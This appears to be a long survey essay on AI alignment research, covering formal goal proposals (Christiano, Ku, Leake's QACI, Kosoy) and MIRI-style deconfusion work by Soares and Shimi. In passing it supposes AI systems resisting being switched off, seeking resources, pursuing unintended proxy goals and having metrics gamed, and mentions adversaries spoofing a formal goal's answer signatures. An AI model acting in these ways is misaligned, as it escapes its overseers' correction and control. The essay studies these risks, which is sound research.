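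A goal of this kind can be exact even if nobody knows its content. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the strategy, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can count those primes, but n is still one particular number that mathematicians can estimate. An AI with a formal goal would similarly have to act on estimates of its goal and improve them as it learned more.

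### The argument from unlimited optimisation

Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, a research organisation working on agent foundations, has argued that the goal must be mathematical. If developers give an AI its goal in words, or point to a concept it has already learned, such as its concept of a person, the AI has to interpret the goal using its own concepts. Those concepts will shift as it learns, and may shift a great deal if it redesigns itself, so a goal that meant the right thing at launch could come to mean something else. Leake wants a goal "fully made of math" because a mathematical expression has the same value whoever works it out.

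Leake tests such a goal by imagining that it is given to an oracle with unlimited computing power. If the oracle would act well, designers can go on to build a limited AI that chooses well enough. If the oracle would act badly, the goal is wrong, even if weaker systems seem to behave well with it. *formal alignment*, a post that surveys several proposals of this type, calls a goal that passes the test "eventually aligned", because in the limit the outcome no longer depends on which system maximises the goal. Leake contrasts this with methods that keep an AI aligned only up to some level of capability. Her approach would work from some level upwards, and she accepts that designers would have to make sure the AI was past that level when they launched it.

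This is a good reason not to let a self-modifying AI decide what its goal means. But a mistaken mathematical definition has as fixed a meaning as a correct one, so the argument gives no assurance that a formal goal will be right. The argument also matters only if somebody builds an AI that pursues a single goal this hard. Leake agrees that current systems are not strong agents with coherent goals, but expects such agents to emerge from current methods, with goals that nobody chose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects a different part of the argument, the claim that an AI's values have to be exactly right.

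Leake sees her work as close to MIRI's, and she quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the idea of agent foundations was "finding a coherent target to try to get into the system by any means". This counts against Bensinger's claim that the research was always about deconfusion, since researchers would have to produce and install a target. But Yudkowsky didn't specify in that remark whether the target had to be a formula, and he allowed that the means might include deep learning.

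### Christiano's idealised deliberation

Paul Christiano published the earliest of these goals in *A formalization of indirect normativity* in April 2012. He wrote in the abstract that he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

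*Superintelligence 21*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the definition. The definition starts with detailed data about a real person. It selects the simplest mathematical system that could have generated the data, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. This system is a virtual copy of the person. The definition then places the copy in an imaginary setting where he has enormous computing power and can create more copies of himself to help him think. The AI's goal is whatever he would eventually report as his value function.

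Christiano thus replaced the question "what is good?" with a question about what one person would conclude after thinking under ideal conditions. Designers do not need to choose between ethical theories or decide what moral claims are about, because the virtual person can work on these problems for as long as he likes. Christiano was also willing to postpone other parts of philosophy. In *Indirect decision theory*, he wrote that he was unconvinced that it was impossible to delegate decision theory to an AI.

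One reader in 2012 thought it was absurd to hand the problem to many imaginary people on imaginary hardware when living researchers could try to solve it themselves. Others replied that the AI would only have to reason about the simulation's output, not run the simulation, and could start doing so on weak hardware. Christiano hoped that if people could reason about the result, an AI as smart as people could too, perhaps by watching or asking them. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons its designers believe it does. One participant still worried that an AI might find no good shortcut and use up the universe's resources on the calculation.

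*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition only appears to avoid ethical choices, and that "the value decisions are simply hidden in implementation decisions". Somebody has to decide whom to copy, how long to let the virtual person think, and whether he can feel hungry. One reason to leave hunger out is that it makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to suffer is also part of what makes people care about each other's suffering.

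Christiano proposed letting the deliberation continue until its conclusions had probably stopped changing, after which its exact length would no longer matter. This does not settle whom to copy or which of that person's bodily feelings to include, because two people could each reach stable conclusions and still disagree.

He later acknowledged that, as a reader of the 2012 version had worried at the time, an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also had a smaller concern, that the imaginary people in the definition would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions. He sketched a replacement that relies on predictions about people who live in the real world, protected by their AI, and refine their views as they go. A strange difficulty with this version is that people in a possible future who realise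 that something in their past was bad have a reason to keep quiet. If they speak up, the AI may decide to bring about a different future, in which they would not exist.

### Ku's MetaEthical.AI

June Ku went further than Christiano and wrote the philosophy as a program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. She introduced the project, MetaEthical.AI, in 2019 with *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, and summed it up as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that nobody could run. Ku did not necessarily trust civilisation to get philosophy right, but she thought it was quite good at well-defined technical problems, so she set out to turn the philosophical problems into technical ones.

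Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The program first works out what each person believes and wants by searching for a decision algorithm, which describes the person in terms of beliefs, preferences and ways of choosing. The algorithm's structure must match the causal processes in the brain. It should also summarise the person's behaviour compactly and make the person as coherent and rational as the other requirements allow. Philosophers call this last requirement charity.

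Behaviour alone would fit too many combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who puts up an umbrella in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off, or want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. She would put up the umbrella in either case, so the program has to examine her brain and apply its standards of simplicity and charity to choose between the two explanations.

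The program then assigns meanings to these mental states. The most basic states refer to the person's own sensations, and the rest get their meaning by combining the basic ones through logic and causation. A thought about a table would refer, roughly, to whatever causes certain patterns of sensation.

Next the program works out what the person should value by her own standards. People have standards for revising their values as well as their factual beliefs. Someone may believe, for instance, that she ought to give up any preference that rests on a factual mistake. The program considers the many ways she might develop, and gives more weight to future versions of her that better satisfy her own standards without changing her values in unrelated ways. Finally it combines the results for different people into a social ranking of outcomes. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* later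 explained this in more readable form.

This approach turns two large philosophical questions into definitions. It treats the question of what makes a thought mean what it does as a search for the best model of a brain, and the question of what a person ought to value as a calculation of how she would change if she met her own standards.

A participant in a discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it was more agnostic about metaethics. The participant worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many of these games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. Such people's standards might include a rule against reconsidering their views, which Ku's program would then follow. Christiano's definition has the same weakness if the person it copies is closed-minded,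 but its designers can choose that person, whereas Ku's program starts from the standards people already have.

Ku has described her code as a scaffold. Someone who rejects one component could replace it with another philosophical theory, and could perhaps replace every component and still keep something of her approach. This makes the work more useful to researchers who disagree with her, but the people who launch an AI would still need to be right about metaethics, because they would have to commit to one version.

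### Leake's QACI

Leake's proposal at Orthogonal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), avoids both a model of the brain and a theory of values. Suppose a researcher opens a file on Monday, works on the question in it, and saves an answer on Friday. The file and the answer are strings of bits on a computer. Leake wants the AI's goal to depend on what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question.

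Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set out the mathematics. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a space of possible universes that computation can describe. Leake and Persson sketch these as runs of a universal quantum Turing machine, a mathematical model of a quantum computer.
2. Find the right universe and the right time by looking for two very large pieces of data, one created before the question and one after it. These might include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of QACI. The AI receives the same data.
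3. Find the question. To do this, consider pairs of programs. The first program splits the state of the world into the question's bits and everything else, and the second puts a world back together from those parts. Simple, fast pairs count for more.
4. Use the second program to build a world in which the file contains a different question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions". Favour changed worlds that share as much of their past as possible with the real one.
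5. Look in the future of the changed world for an answer that carries a particular digital signature.
6. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives a score to every action the AI could take. Combine the scores across all the hypotheses about where the question is. The AI then chooses a single action that it expects to score well.

The researcher would not have to solve ethics in a week, because her answer could be a formula that runs the same procedure on further questions. She could then pass unfinished work to another counterfactual version of herself.

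Leake and Persson need to define what it means for some bits to be located in the world, and what would have happened if those bits had been different, but they do not need to define "person", "happiness" or any other concept that people care about. Orthogonal regards this as easier than making an AI maximise something as simple as diamonds. Maximising diamonds would require someone to define what counts as a diamond in whatever physics turns out to be true, whereas QACI would only require people to identify data with a causal connection to a human being, who would supply the rest.

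The example question still contains the word "good", but a person reads it, inside a calculation whose definition is fixed, and the AI does not decide what it means. If Leake's argument works, a goal can depend on undefined words as long as a human interprets them.

Leake and Persson say most of the critical details are in place, which seems optimistic. Their answer signatures, for example, depend on a function that people can calculate but the AI cannot, even with superintelligent tricks. They have not defined this function, but suggest people might use a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary ones. They also hope to find a more formal way to check that nobody is cheating. They are undecided about how to combine the scores. Averaging is the simplest method, but they think a bargaining rule might make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another.

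### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy works in the opposite order: she first develops a mathematical theory of learning agents and then derives a proposal for alignment from it. Petillo introduced an interview with her about this programme by noting that philosophical language makes questions about AI goals accessible to everyone, but its imprecision also makes them intractable.

Part of Kosoy's theory deals with how to learn when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, a problem that Solomonoff induction leaves open. In one of the papers Kosoy lists, a hypothesis can assign a set of probability distributions to each decision, instead of just one. A learner could then suppose that a coin lands heads between one third and two thirds of the time. This is true of a fair coin, so the learner has no reason to swing between the false hypotheses that it lands heads exactly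 one third or exactly two thirds of the time.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview, also describes a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, designed so that an AI would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. She calls the protocol "hypothesized", claiming less for it than Ku and Leake claim for their definitions. The advantage of proving theorems about learning first is that they may be useful even if the protocol fails.

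### When the definition is wrong

Ku argues for deriving values by a general method partly because human values are complicated, and leaving out one aspect of them could have very bad results. The same reasoning applies to her own definition and the others. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes this point with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. Even if a function closely approximates the right one in ordinary situations, an AI that maximises it may produce an entirely different world, because the AI will look for extraordinary situations where the function's value is high.

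Researchers can catch some mistakes before then. In a comment on the Berkeley summary, a reader pointed out that Ku's method of combining people's values produced only a ranking of outcomes, which is not enough for an AI that has to take risks. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B and B is better than C, and the AI must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. With this same ranking, B is better if the outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, since the coin toss is worth 5 on average, but the coin toss is better if they are worth 10, 1 and 0. Ku agreed and said she would probably have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

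The reader also pointed out that the social compromise depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, because treating two outcomes as the same changes how far apart people's preferences appear. Ku answered that her initial version took this division as given, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI's own model of the world. That version therefore doesn't address Leake's main worry, because she expects an AI's way of dividing up the world to change as it learns.

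Leake and Persson also had to guard against sabotage. Their formula looks for a particular string of bits, so an adversary elsewhere in the universe could create the same string and supply its own answers. They respond by preferring the match closest in time. They found this problem by thinking about it, and nobody can be sure there are no others like it.

The exchange with Ku supports the claim that writing an idea down precisely helps other people to criticise it. But the error concerned a basic feature of decisions under risk, and it took an attentive reader to see it. Ku's automated tests covered about 42% of her procedures, mostly the easier ones, and had found mainly minor bugs. Such tests can check whether a program does what its author intended, but not whether the intention was right.

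Critics have raised a deeper objection to indirect normativity in general. People who deliberate for centuries might pressure each other socially or become twisted in ways nobody can now foresee. If it makes sense to say that their conclusions could be wrong, then "good" does not mean "what they would conclude". A defender can accept this and reply that an AI's goal need not define "good" as long as it leads to good outcomes. The people in the definition can also discuss these dangers and take precautions. But this gives up some of the certainty that made mathematics attractive, because the outcome depends on a forecast about human behaviour in conditions nobody has experienced.

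Some failures might come from outside the definition. A commenter on *an argument against indirect normativity*, who doubted that Christiano's approach was on the right track, pointed out that other agents might blackmail an AI and gain control of it. He said nobody yet knew how to describe an agent that gives others no incentive to blackmail it. In his view this problem affects many designs, whether or not their goals are indirect, so even a perfect formal goal would not make an AI safe without further work on decision theory.

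### Computing the goal and putting it into an AI

A reader of Ku's 2019 post expected her code to contain steps that nobody knows how to carry out, such as working out the values of a person's rational self. Ku replied that, as far as she knew, the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and she thought a finite approximation could replace it. She admitted that the rest might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. Her reply shows that the steps are defined, but the reader's objection still holds in practice because no one could collect the brain models the program needs or finish the calculation.

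*The formal goal is a pointer* gives a more general defence. A self-improving AI will eventually build a very good model of human values, because humans are part of the world it is trying to understand. The formal goal therefore only has to point to those values clearly enough for the AI to tell what it should maximise, and designers do not have to calculate the values or even know them.

This answers the complaint that the AI would have to simulate everything, but estimates can be bad. Mathematicians can prove how far off an estimate of the number of primes below an enormous number might be, but no one has a comparable guarantee for an estimate of what a researcher would have written in a counterfactual world. An AI might take irreversible actions while its estimate was still poor. In the comments on the same post, a critic objected that the plan leaves an unsettled area of philosophy to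 the AI, and said it seems unsafe to assume that the AI will handle it correctly by default.

The choice of person also matters. The post's defender was 60% confident that almost everyone, including Mao Zedong and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, would reach nearly the same values with enough rationality and a good enough decision theory. That is low confidence for a premise on which everyone else's future would depend. The defender conceded that if he was wrong, the only sure solution was to be the person whose values the AI uses.

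Even with a correct formal goal, developers would still need to build an AI that pursues it. They train neural networks by adjusting them to score better on many examples, but nobody can calculate a score from QACI or MetaEthical.AI for even one example. They could train a network on people's guesses about the score, but the network might then learn to match the guesses instead of pursue the goal. They could also describe the goal to a language model in its instructions, but the model would have to interpret the description, which is what Leake wants to avoid.

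Leake does not claim that current methods can do this. "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI", she writes, by which she means a new kind of system, designed from the start to take a formal goal as input. She lists building such a system among her open problems, under the name "formal inner alignment". She expects it to be much easier than giving a goal to an ordinary network, because the goal is exact and the system is general. She also warns that publishing progress on it could be dangerous, since a system that can maximise any formal goal could maximise a bad one. The risk of publishing makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the problem is as easy as she expects.

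When people object that nobody will build this in time, Leake answers that the large AI companies might eventually join the effort, and that researchers can use today's AI systems to help design the new one. She thinks the plan would save fewer than half of possible futures, and perhaps fewer than a tenth, but that these would be most of the futures that anyone saves.

### The projects by 2026

Kosoy's programme shows the clearest signs of continuing work. In 2025 Kosoy described herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and a doctoral student at the Technion, with the same research serving all three roles. In April 2025 she announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision theory, her approach to reasoning with sets of probability distributions. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to October 2025 lectures for alignment researchers and a January 2026 call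 for applications to her mentorship. The recent papers are mostly about learning theory, and Physicalist Superimitation remains a hypothesis.

Christiano never presented his 2012 goal as a solution, and he soon explored ways to do without a goal. He proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if they considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano thought this would be easier to define than a goal and would tolerate errors better. One drawback is that, in chess, the agent will choose moves the overseer thinks are good over better moves the overseer does not understand. Christiano has also said that later ideas mostly superseded his method of defining a person as the simplest model that fits the data.

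In comments collected on her forum profile, Ku says that she has developed and programmed a formal theory of meaning and ethics and used it to construct a goal for AI. She thinks that, with more work on the details, it could also solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it. The program is still only a specification, because nobody can build a computer that could run it.

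QACI is less well documented. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* is an index of posts about the proposal, and Leake promised to keep the index up to date as the research progressed. It is unclear whether anyone is still developing QACI in 2026.

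## The case for resolving particular confusions

Anyone who writes a formal goal for an AI must first decide what counts as a person, an answer or a value. Supporters of deconfusion doubt that researchers understand these notions well enough to define them yet. They also think that clearer thinking is worth having even if nobody ever puts the resulting definitions into a machine. The fullest statement of this view is the research update that MIRI (2018) published under Nate Soares's name. Several staff members wrote it, but Soares endorsed it and many of the ideas were his.

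### Soares's argument

The child in Soares's example is puzzled by infinity because subtracting it from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" seems to show that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century concepts remove the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if someone can pair off their members with none left over. If you put eight new objects in front of the whole numbers, you can still pair the enlarged collection with the original by moving each number along eight places, so adding eight doesn't change the size. But taking an infinite collection away from the whole numbers has no single result. Taking away all of them leaves nothing, taking away only those above eight leaves eight, and taking away the even ones leaves infinitely many. Subtracting infinity from both sides is therefore invalid, much like dividing by zero.

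Soares could learn these concepts as a student without being as good a mathematician as Cantor. His strategy depends on this kind of transfer. If a few people can do the difficult thinking and pass on the result, they can help whoever eventually builds advanced AI, even if the builders never do that thinking themselves.

Soares finds the same pattern in the history of physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could communicate only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read this work and, as Soares tells it, expressed the intuitions in three lines of mathematics. Soares compresses the history, since Maxwell's 1865 paper contained twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others later reduced to the four that students learn today. But the full history also fits his point that understanding becomes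 easier to pass on as people distil it.

In each of these examples the confusion was resolved with mathematics, which is awkward for the view that a formula is only one tool among several. Soares says that formalisation let these fields start building properly and quickly. But his other main example contains almost no mathematics. He recalls that conversations about AI risk in 1998 tended to go in circles. People would say that the economy was already superintelligent, or that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. By 2018, a 14-year-old could skip those conversations by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which makes its case mostly in prose.

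Soares adds that machine-learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after its main proponents made their concepts coherent. This is weaker evidence for deconfusion, because deep learning also made rapid progress in those years and could have changed the scientists' minds by itself.

Soares applies this to AI because he thinks smarter-than-human systems will bring enormous forces of optimisation to bear on the world, and that the larger these forces are, the more precisely people have to aim them. But he suspects that current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are not precise enough for this, even when careful people use them. Part of his evidence is that, if pressed to explain the two words, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense.

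He worries that developers could build AGI without resolving this confusion. Evolution produced human intelligence without any model of how intelligence works, by selecting for genes that spread. Human brains pursue goals that only correlate with spreading genes, which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, developers who train a large system to score well on one target might get a system that pursues another.

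Soares also gives an example of a question that he cannot yet ask properly. Chess and Go programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason about a board, and intuitively people need not worry that they will take over the world, however much computing power they get. Some difficulties of alignment seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require a correct theory of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world while believing that forests were full of spirits. Perhaps the system must contain a small representation of all of reality, but then somebody has to explain why the hunter-gatherer's beliefs count as one and a model of a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that even these questions are confused.

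He concludes that researchers cannot yet state the alignment problem precisely, and that doing so would be "half the battle". He can therefore value a result even if it doesn't tell anyone how to build an aligned AI. He was excited about logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, because a few years earlier nobody had been able to write one down. He readily agrees that machine-learning researchers have no practical use for it.

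The step from "we cannot explain this clearly" to "we cannot safely build it" is the most open to doubt. People have often built things before they understood them. Steam engines worked for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics.

### The rocket analogy

Soares refers his readers to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky about a case where building first would go badly. It is set in a world where people have developed aircraft and rockets by trial and error, without discovering Newton's laws or calculus. They want to land on the Moon. Beth studies the mathematics of how rockets travel, and Alfonso cannot see why she works on such abstract questions when there are craft to improve.

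One of Beth's problems is how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth and returning to its starting point. A cannonball has no engine and Beth can ignore the wind, so this is the simplest version of a problem that the designers of a Moon rocket will also face. In the real world, Newton used the same thought experiment. A ball fired horizontally falls to the ground, and a faster ball lands further away. At a certain speed, the ground curves away beneath the ball as quickly as the ball falls, so it never lands. Near the Earth's surface, without air, this speed is √(gr), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometres per second. This answer shows that orbiting is a kind of falling. A designer who does not know this will look for the wrong things, although knowing it is not enough to build a rocket.

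Beth's cannonball stands for one of MIRI's own topics, the "tiling agents" problem of how an AI can be confident that the successors it builds will keep behaving as intended. MIRI's earlier essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* also used the rocket analogy, dividing a Moon mission into three jobs. The first is getting a rocket safely off the Earth, and the second is choosing a landing site, which may change at the last minute as new data comes in. The third job, alignment, is the technical work of getting the rocket to that site, which takes more than pointing it at the Moon.

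Readers of the dialogue noticed that it omits the main reason for doing the theory first, which is that there may be no second chance after a failure. If a rocket misses the Moon, its builders can study what happened and launch another. One reader rewrote the conversation so that the first rocket to fly very high and miss destroys the Earth. Others answered that the dialogue was only meant to describe a type of work, and that the case for getting AI right the first time appears elsewhere. This is a fair defence, but the analogy still does not answer the example of the steam engine. Someone who expects to learn from early failures with weaker AI systems has no reason to change their mind after reading the dialogue.

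A second complaint was that Beth's theory would give her nearly everything she needs, because everyone knows where the Moon is, but nobody can say precisely what an AI should aim for. The earlier essay deals with this by treating choosing the target as a separate job. On that view, even fully resolving the confusion about "aiming" would leave questions about values for someone else to answer.

### Obstacles on the way to a design

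Bensinger told Shimi that MIRI ran into problems with self-reference and counterfactuals while sketching an aligned AI, and did not choose them for their philosophical importance. These problems are easy to run into, because they arise for almost the simplest design possible.

Consider a program that can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code, tries to prove what it will receive for each choice, and picks the choice with the better proven result. In ordinary logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant describe how this can trap the program:

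1. Let C be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".
2. If the program finds a proof of C, it takes the $5.
3. Both halves of C are then true, the second because the program does not take the $10.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. The program's axioms are strong enough to establish this, and by Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, C is provable.
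5. A program that comes across this proof first leaves the $10 on the table.

The problem of counterfactuals arises here because the designer wrongly assumed that "what would happen if I did this?" could be translated into an "if" statement about the program's own code. Nothing is wrong with the program's logic or its preferences.

Self-reference causes trouble when an AI designs an improved version of itself. Suppose the new version will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. Before approving the design, the old version would try to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about its own proofs could prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent AI cannot prove that everything proved by a successor with the same axioms is true. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation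 can prove less than the last. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

Bensinger also told Shimi what he hoped to gain from being less confused. Developers might find approaches to AGI that let them understand what cognitive work a system is doing internally. They might also be able to ensure that none of its computing power goes into solving problems they did not intend, or limit how much it thinks about a task. These practical aims support his claim that the work was never philosophy for its own sake. But he did not explain how work on the problem of the $10 would achieve any of them, so his account does not answer Rohin Shah's objection that the path from clearer theory to safer machines has too many uncertain steps.

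### Shimi's wider version

LessWrong's page on deconfusion distinguishes a narrow sense, the branch of alignment research that Soares described, from a broad sense that applies to any subject. Adam Shimi has done the most to develop the broad sense. His doctoral thesis on distributed computing clarified how an existing formalism related to the models that other researchers used. It proposed no new algorithms or impossibility results, and nobody in his laboratory quite knew what to do with it. He later decided that he had been doing deconfusion.

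Shimi (2021), in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, defined deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing the object of thought to better-understood ideas, "with an application in mind". Some early readers objected that theoretical work may have no application. He answered that anything can count as one, including curiosity. Almost any work therefore meets the requirement, but it still affects how a researcher proceeds. For example, someone who wants to understand "agency" in order to predict when an AI will resist being switched off needs only a version of the idea that helps with that prediction, not the essence of agency.

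Shimi lists several signs of confusion. A person may say one thing about a concept and later say the opposite, or change the meaning of a word halfway through an argument without noticing. They may have intuitions about only a tiny fraction of the cases the concept should cover. Two people may argue about the concept for hours without finding where they disagree. He excludes ordinary ignorance, which a person can fix by studying a good textbook. By this standard, the mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, while a ten-year-old who doesn't understand it today is only ignorant.

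He describes three kinds of product. One is a handle, which explains the confusing concept in clearer terms. The best handle is a formal definition that leaves exactly the right amount of freedom, but a definition in plain words, a list of examples or even a story can also work. His examples from alignment include Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking and Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, a story about how alignment might go wrong. Christiano's story gives people particular events to discuss when they might otherwise have argued about "catastrophe" in general.

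A language is a set of basic concepts from which people can build handles. Researchers need one when they keep finding that the notions they want to use are unclear. Shimi counts MIRI's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets as languages. He also counts *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, because it divided the alignment problem in a new way and partly clarified each part.

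A translation links the confusing topic to a field that people already understand, so they don't have to invent a new language. Shimi knew of no example from alignment, but his examples from computer science include Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which connected electronic circuits with Boolean logic. Once engineers could read a circuit as a logical formula, they could simplify the circuit by simplifying the formula.

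Shimi credits Abram Demski with comparing deconfusion to writing a function that you do not yet know how to write. A programmer who can only list the right outputs for many inputs one by one has something like a pile of intuitions with no common core. Writing the function corresponds to making a handle, and redesigning the code it relies on corresponds to making a language. Sometimes the programmer discovers that a function in an existing library already does what is needed, which corresponds to a translation.

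Philosophers have a similar practice called conceptual engineering, in which they design concepts for a purpose instead of looking for the essence of existing ones. Shimi accepts that this is close to making handles, but he does not think it covers languages or translations. He also finds "engineering" an odd description of writing a story about AI failure, and did not want to inherit philosophers' debates about the term. These are mostly reasons for choosing another word. His insistence on an application is very much in the spirit of conceptual engineering and separates him from anyone who hopes to discover what rationality or agency really is.

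The wider version also makes deconfusion relevant to researchers who work on neural networks. For example, to detect deception in a trained model, they first have to decide what would count as deception. But Shimi does not count all good research as deconfusion. Proposed solutions to alignment are mostly problem-solving, and so is interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks) once researchers know what they are looking for.

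### Two traps of formalisation

Shimi trained in theoretical computer science, where he could check his results against the standards of mathematics. In August 2021 he described how this background had misled him. Informal arguments would seem convincing one day and flawed the next, and he would turn with relief to equations because they looked more like real research.

One trap is to write down an ad hoc definition and then study it in place of the idea. The researcher can prove things about the definition, so the work seems to be going well. But if the definition never captured the idea, the results aren't about what the researcher set out to understand. Shimi thinks the danger is largely emotional, because people become attached to a formalism they have built and stop looking for cases where it fails.

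The other trap is to judge a definition by mathematical standards that don't suit its purpose. Shimi thinks most deconfusion needs only basic mathematical objects, such as graphs and probability distributions, rather than the sophisticated ones mathematicians admire. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory may be an exception, though he was unsure whether she could have used simpler tools. Mathematicians also value elegance, but an elegant model that omits a crucial detail describes the concept less well than a messy one that includes it. They like general results too, but there is little point in extending a definition to exotic spaces that will never come up.

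Shimi suggested several precautions. Researchers can imagine that their definition has already failed and ask what went wrong, or construct several models that contradict one another, so that they cannot just adopt the first. They can also put off writing any mathematics for a while. He learned this last approach from MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, who keeps his ideas vague until they settle into a final form. But Shimi expected his warning to harm people trained in philosophy or most social sciences, where formal models are rare, and he encouraged them to build more.

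### A definition of goal-directedness

Shimi's own example of the first trap was his post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, in which he tried to define what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on this concept. An AI with almost any goal may have reasons to acquire resources or avoid being switched off, whereas a system without goals might not. Most people would hesitate to attribute goals to a thermostat, but it is hard to say exactly what it lacks.

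Shimi wanted to answer the question from behaviour alone. He imagined a program, π, that acts in a large but finite set of environments, and supposed that an observer knows everything it would do in all of them. A goal, g, picks out certain states in each environment as the ones to reach. The shortest description of the goal has to be shorter than the shortest description of the program. Otherwise the observer could define a system's goal as whatever the system happens to do, and even a rock would have the goal of lying where it lies. For every possible goal, Shimi then calculated four numbers between 0 and 1:

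| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How long the shortest description of the goal is, K(g), rescaled as 1 − 1/K(g) |
| Generalisation | How often the program reaches the goal when it is reachable, with a correction for goals that random behaviour would soon reach too |
| Efficiency | The steps an ideal pursuer of the goal would need, divided by the steps the program takes, averaged over the cases where the program succeeds |
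| Explainability | How well the program's actions match those favoured by a reasonably competent pursuer of the goal |

John Wentworth objected first to the title. A sufficient statistic summarises all the information in some data that bears on a question. For example, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. To use the term, Shimi needed to show that nothing else about a system could affect how goal-directed it is, but he hadn't done so.

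Wentworth then asked why Shimi had chosen these particular formulas. The explainability number uses a function q that scores each available action by how well it serves the goal. At each step, it compares the best available score with the score of the action that the program took:

(best score − score of the action taken) ÷ best score

Suppose the best action scores 10 and the program takes one that scores 8. The deviation is 2/10, or 20%. If we add 90 to every score, the order of the actions and the differences between their scores stay the same, so q still represents the same goal. But the deviation is now 2/100, or 2%, and the goal appears to explain the program's behaviour much better. The result depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write the goal down.

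Wentworth warned Shimi not to concentrate on repairing this formula, because he saw a more general problem. If several formulas seem equally plausible but give different answers, nobody understands the concept well enough to choose between them. Any formula picked at that point is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, a developer who had to achieve a high explainability number could add an enormous constant to every score.

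Shimi agreed after a private conversation. He came to see his requirements for the concept as a set of equations and the correct definition as their solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to present one of them as the answer, just as it would be to conclude from x + y = 10 that x is 3. He went back to working out requirements that only one definition could meet.

Another reader asked how the numbers related to safety, and whether a lower number meant a safer system. Shimi replied that the pattern across many goals might reveal something, for instance if one goal generalised far better than all the others, but he had not yet worked this out, so the numbers still had no application to safety. He had written a post arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking at how people would use the concept, but he later admitted that this was wrong.

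Wentworth's remedy is to formalise only what one use of the concept requires, then do the same for other uses and look for a definition that unifies them. Wentworth does not generally expect a good result from fewer than three uses, and compares the process to triangulation. The uses should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. For goal-directedness, a researcher might ask what the concept has to do in an argument about AIs seeking resources, in a test of whether a trained network has acquired an unintended goal, and in an explanation of how animals find food. A formula that suits only one of these is probably a proxy for something narrower.

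In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi wrote that he had produced "many confused and confusing ideas" about how goal-directedness relates to behaviour. He had seemed to imply that researchers should never look inside a system to judge whether it has goals, which he did not believe.

The failure of this definition did not show that the concept cannot be defined mathematically. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed another formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It adapts a method already used to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, so it may be an example of the translation that Shimi could not find in 2021. The paper proves that the measure meets several requirements and tests it in small experiments. This is closer to what Wentworth wanted, though the proof does not rule out other measures that meet the same requirements.

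### Whether complete deconfusion ends in mathematics

A reader of Shimi's warning about the traps suggested that clearing up a confusion and formalising an idea differ less than they seem to. The reader argued that people who are truly no longer confused about something should be able to formalise it with little further effort, and that anyone who cannot may understand it less well than they think. A researcher might therefore write a program or definition with no practical use, just to check their own understanding.

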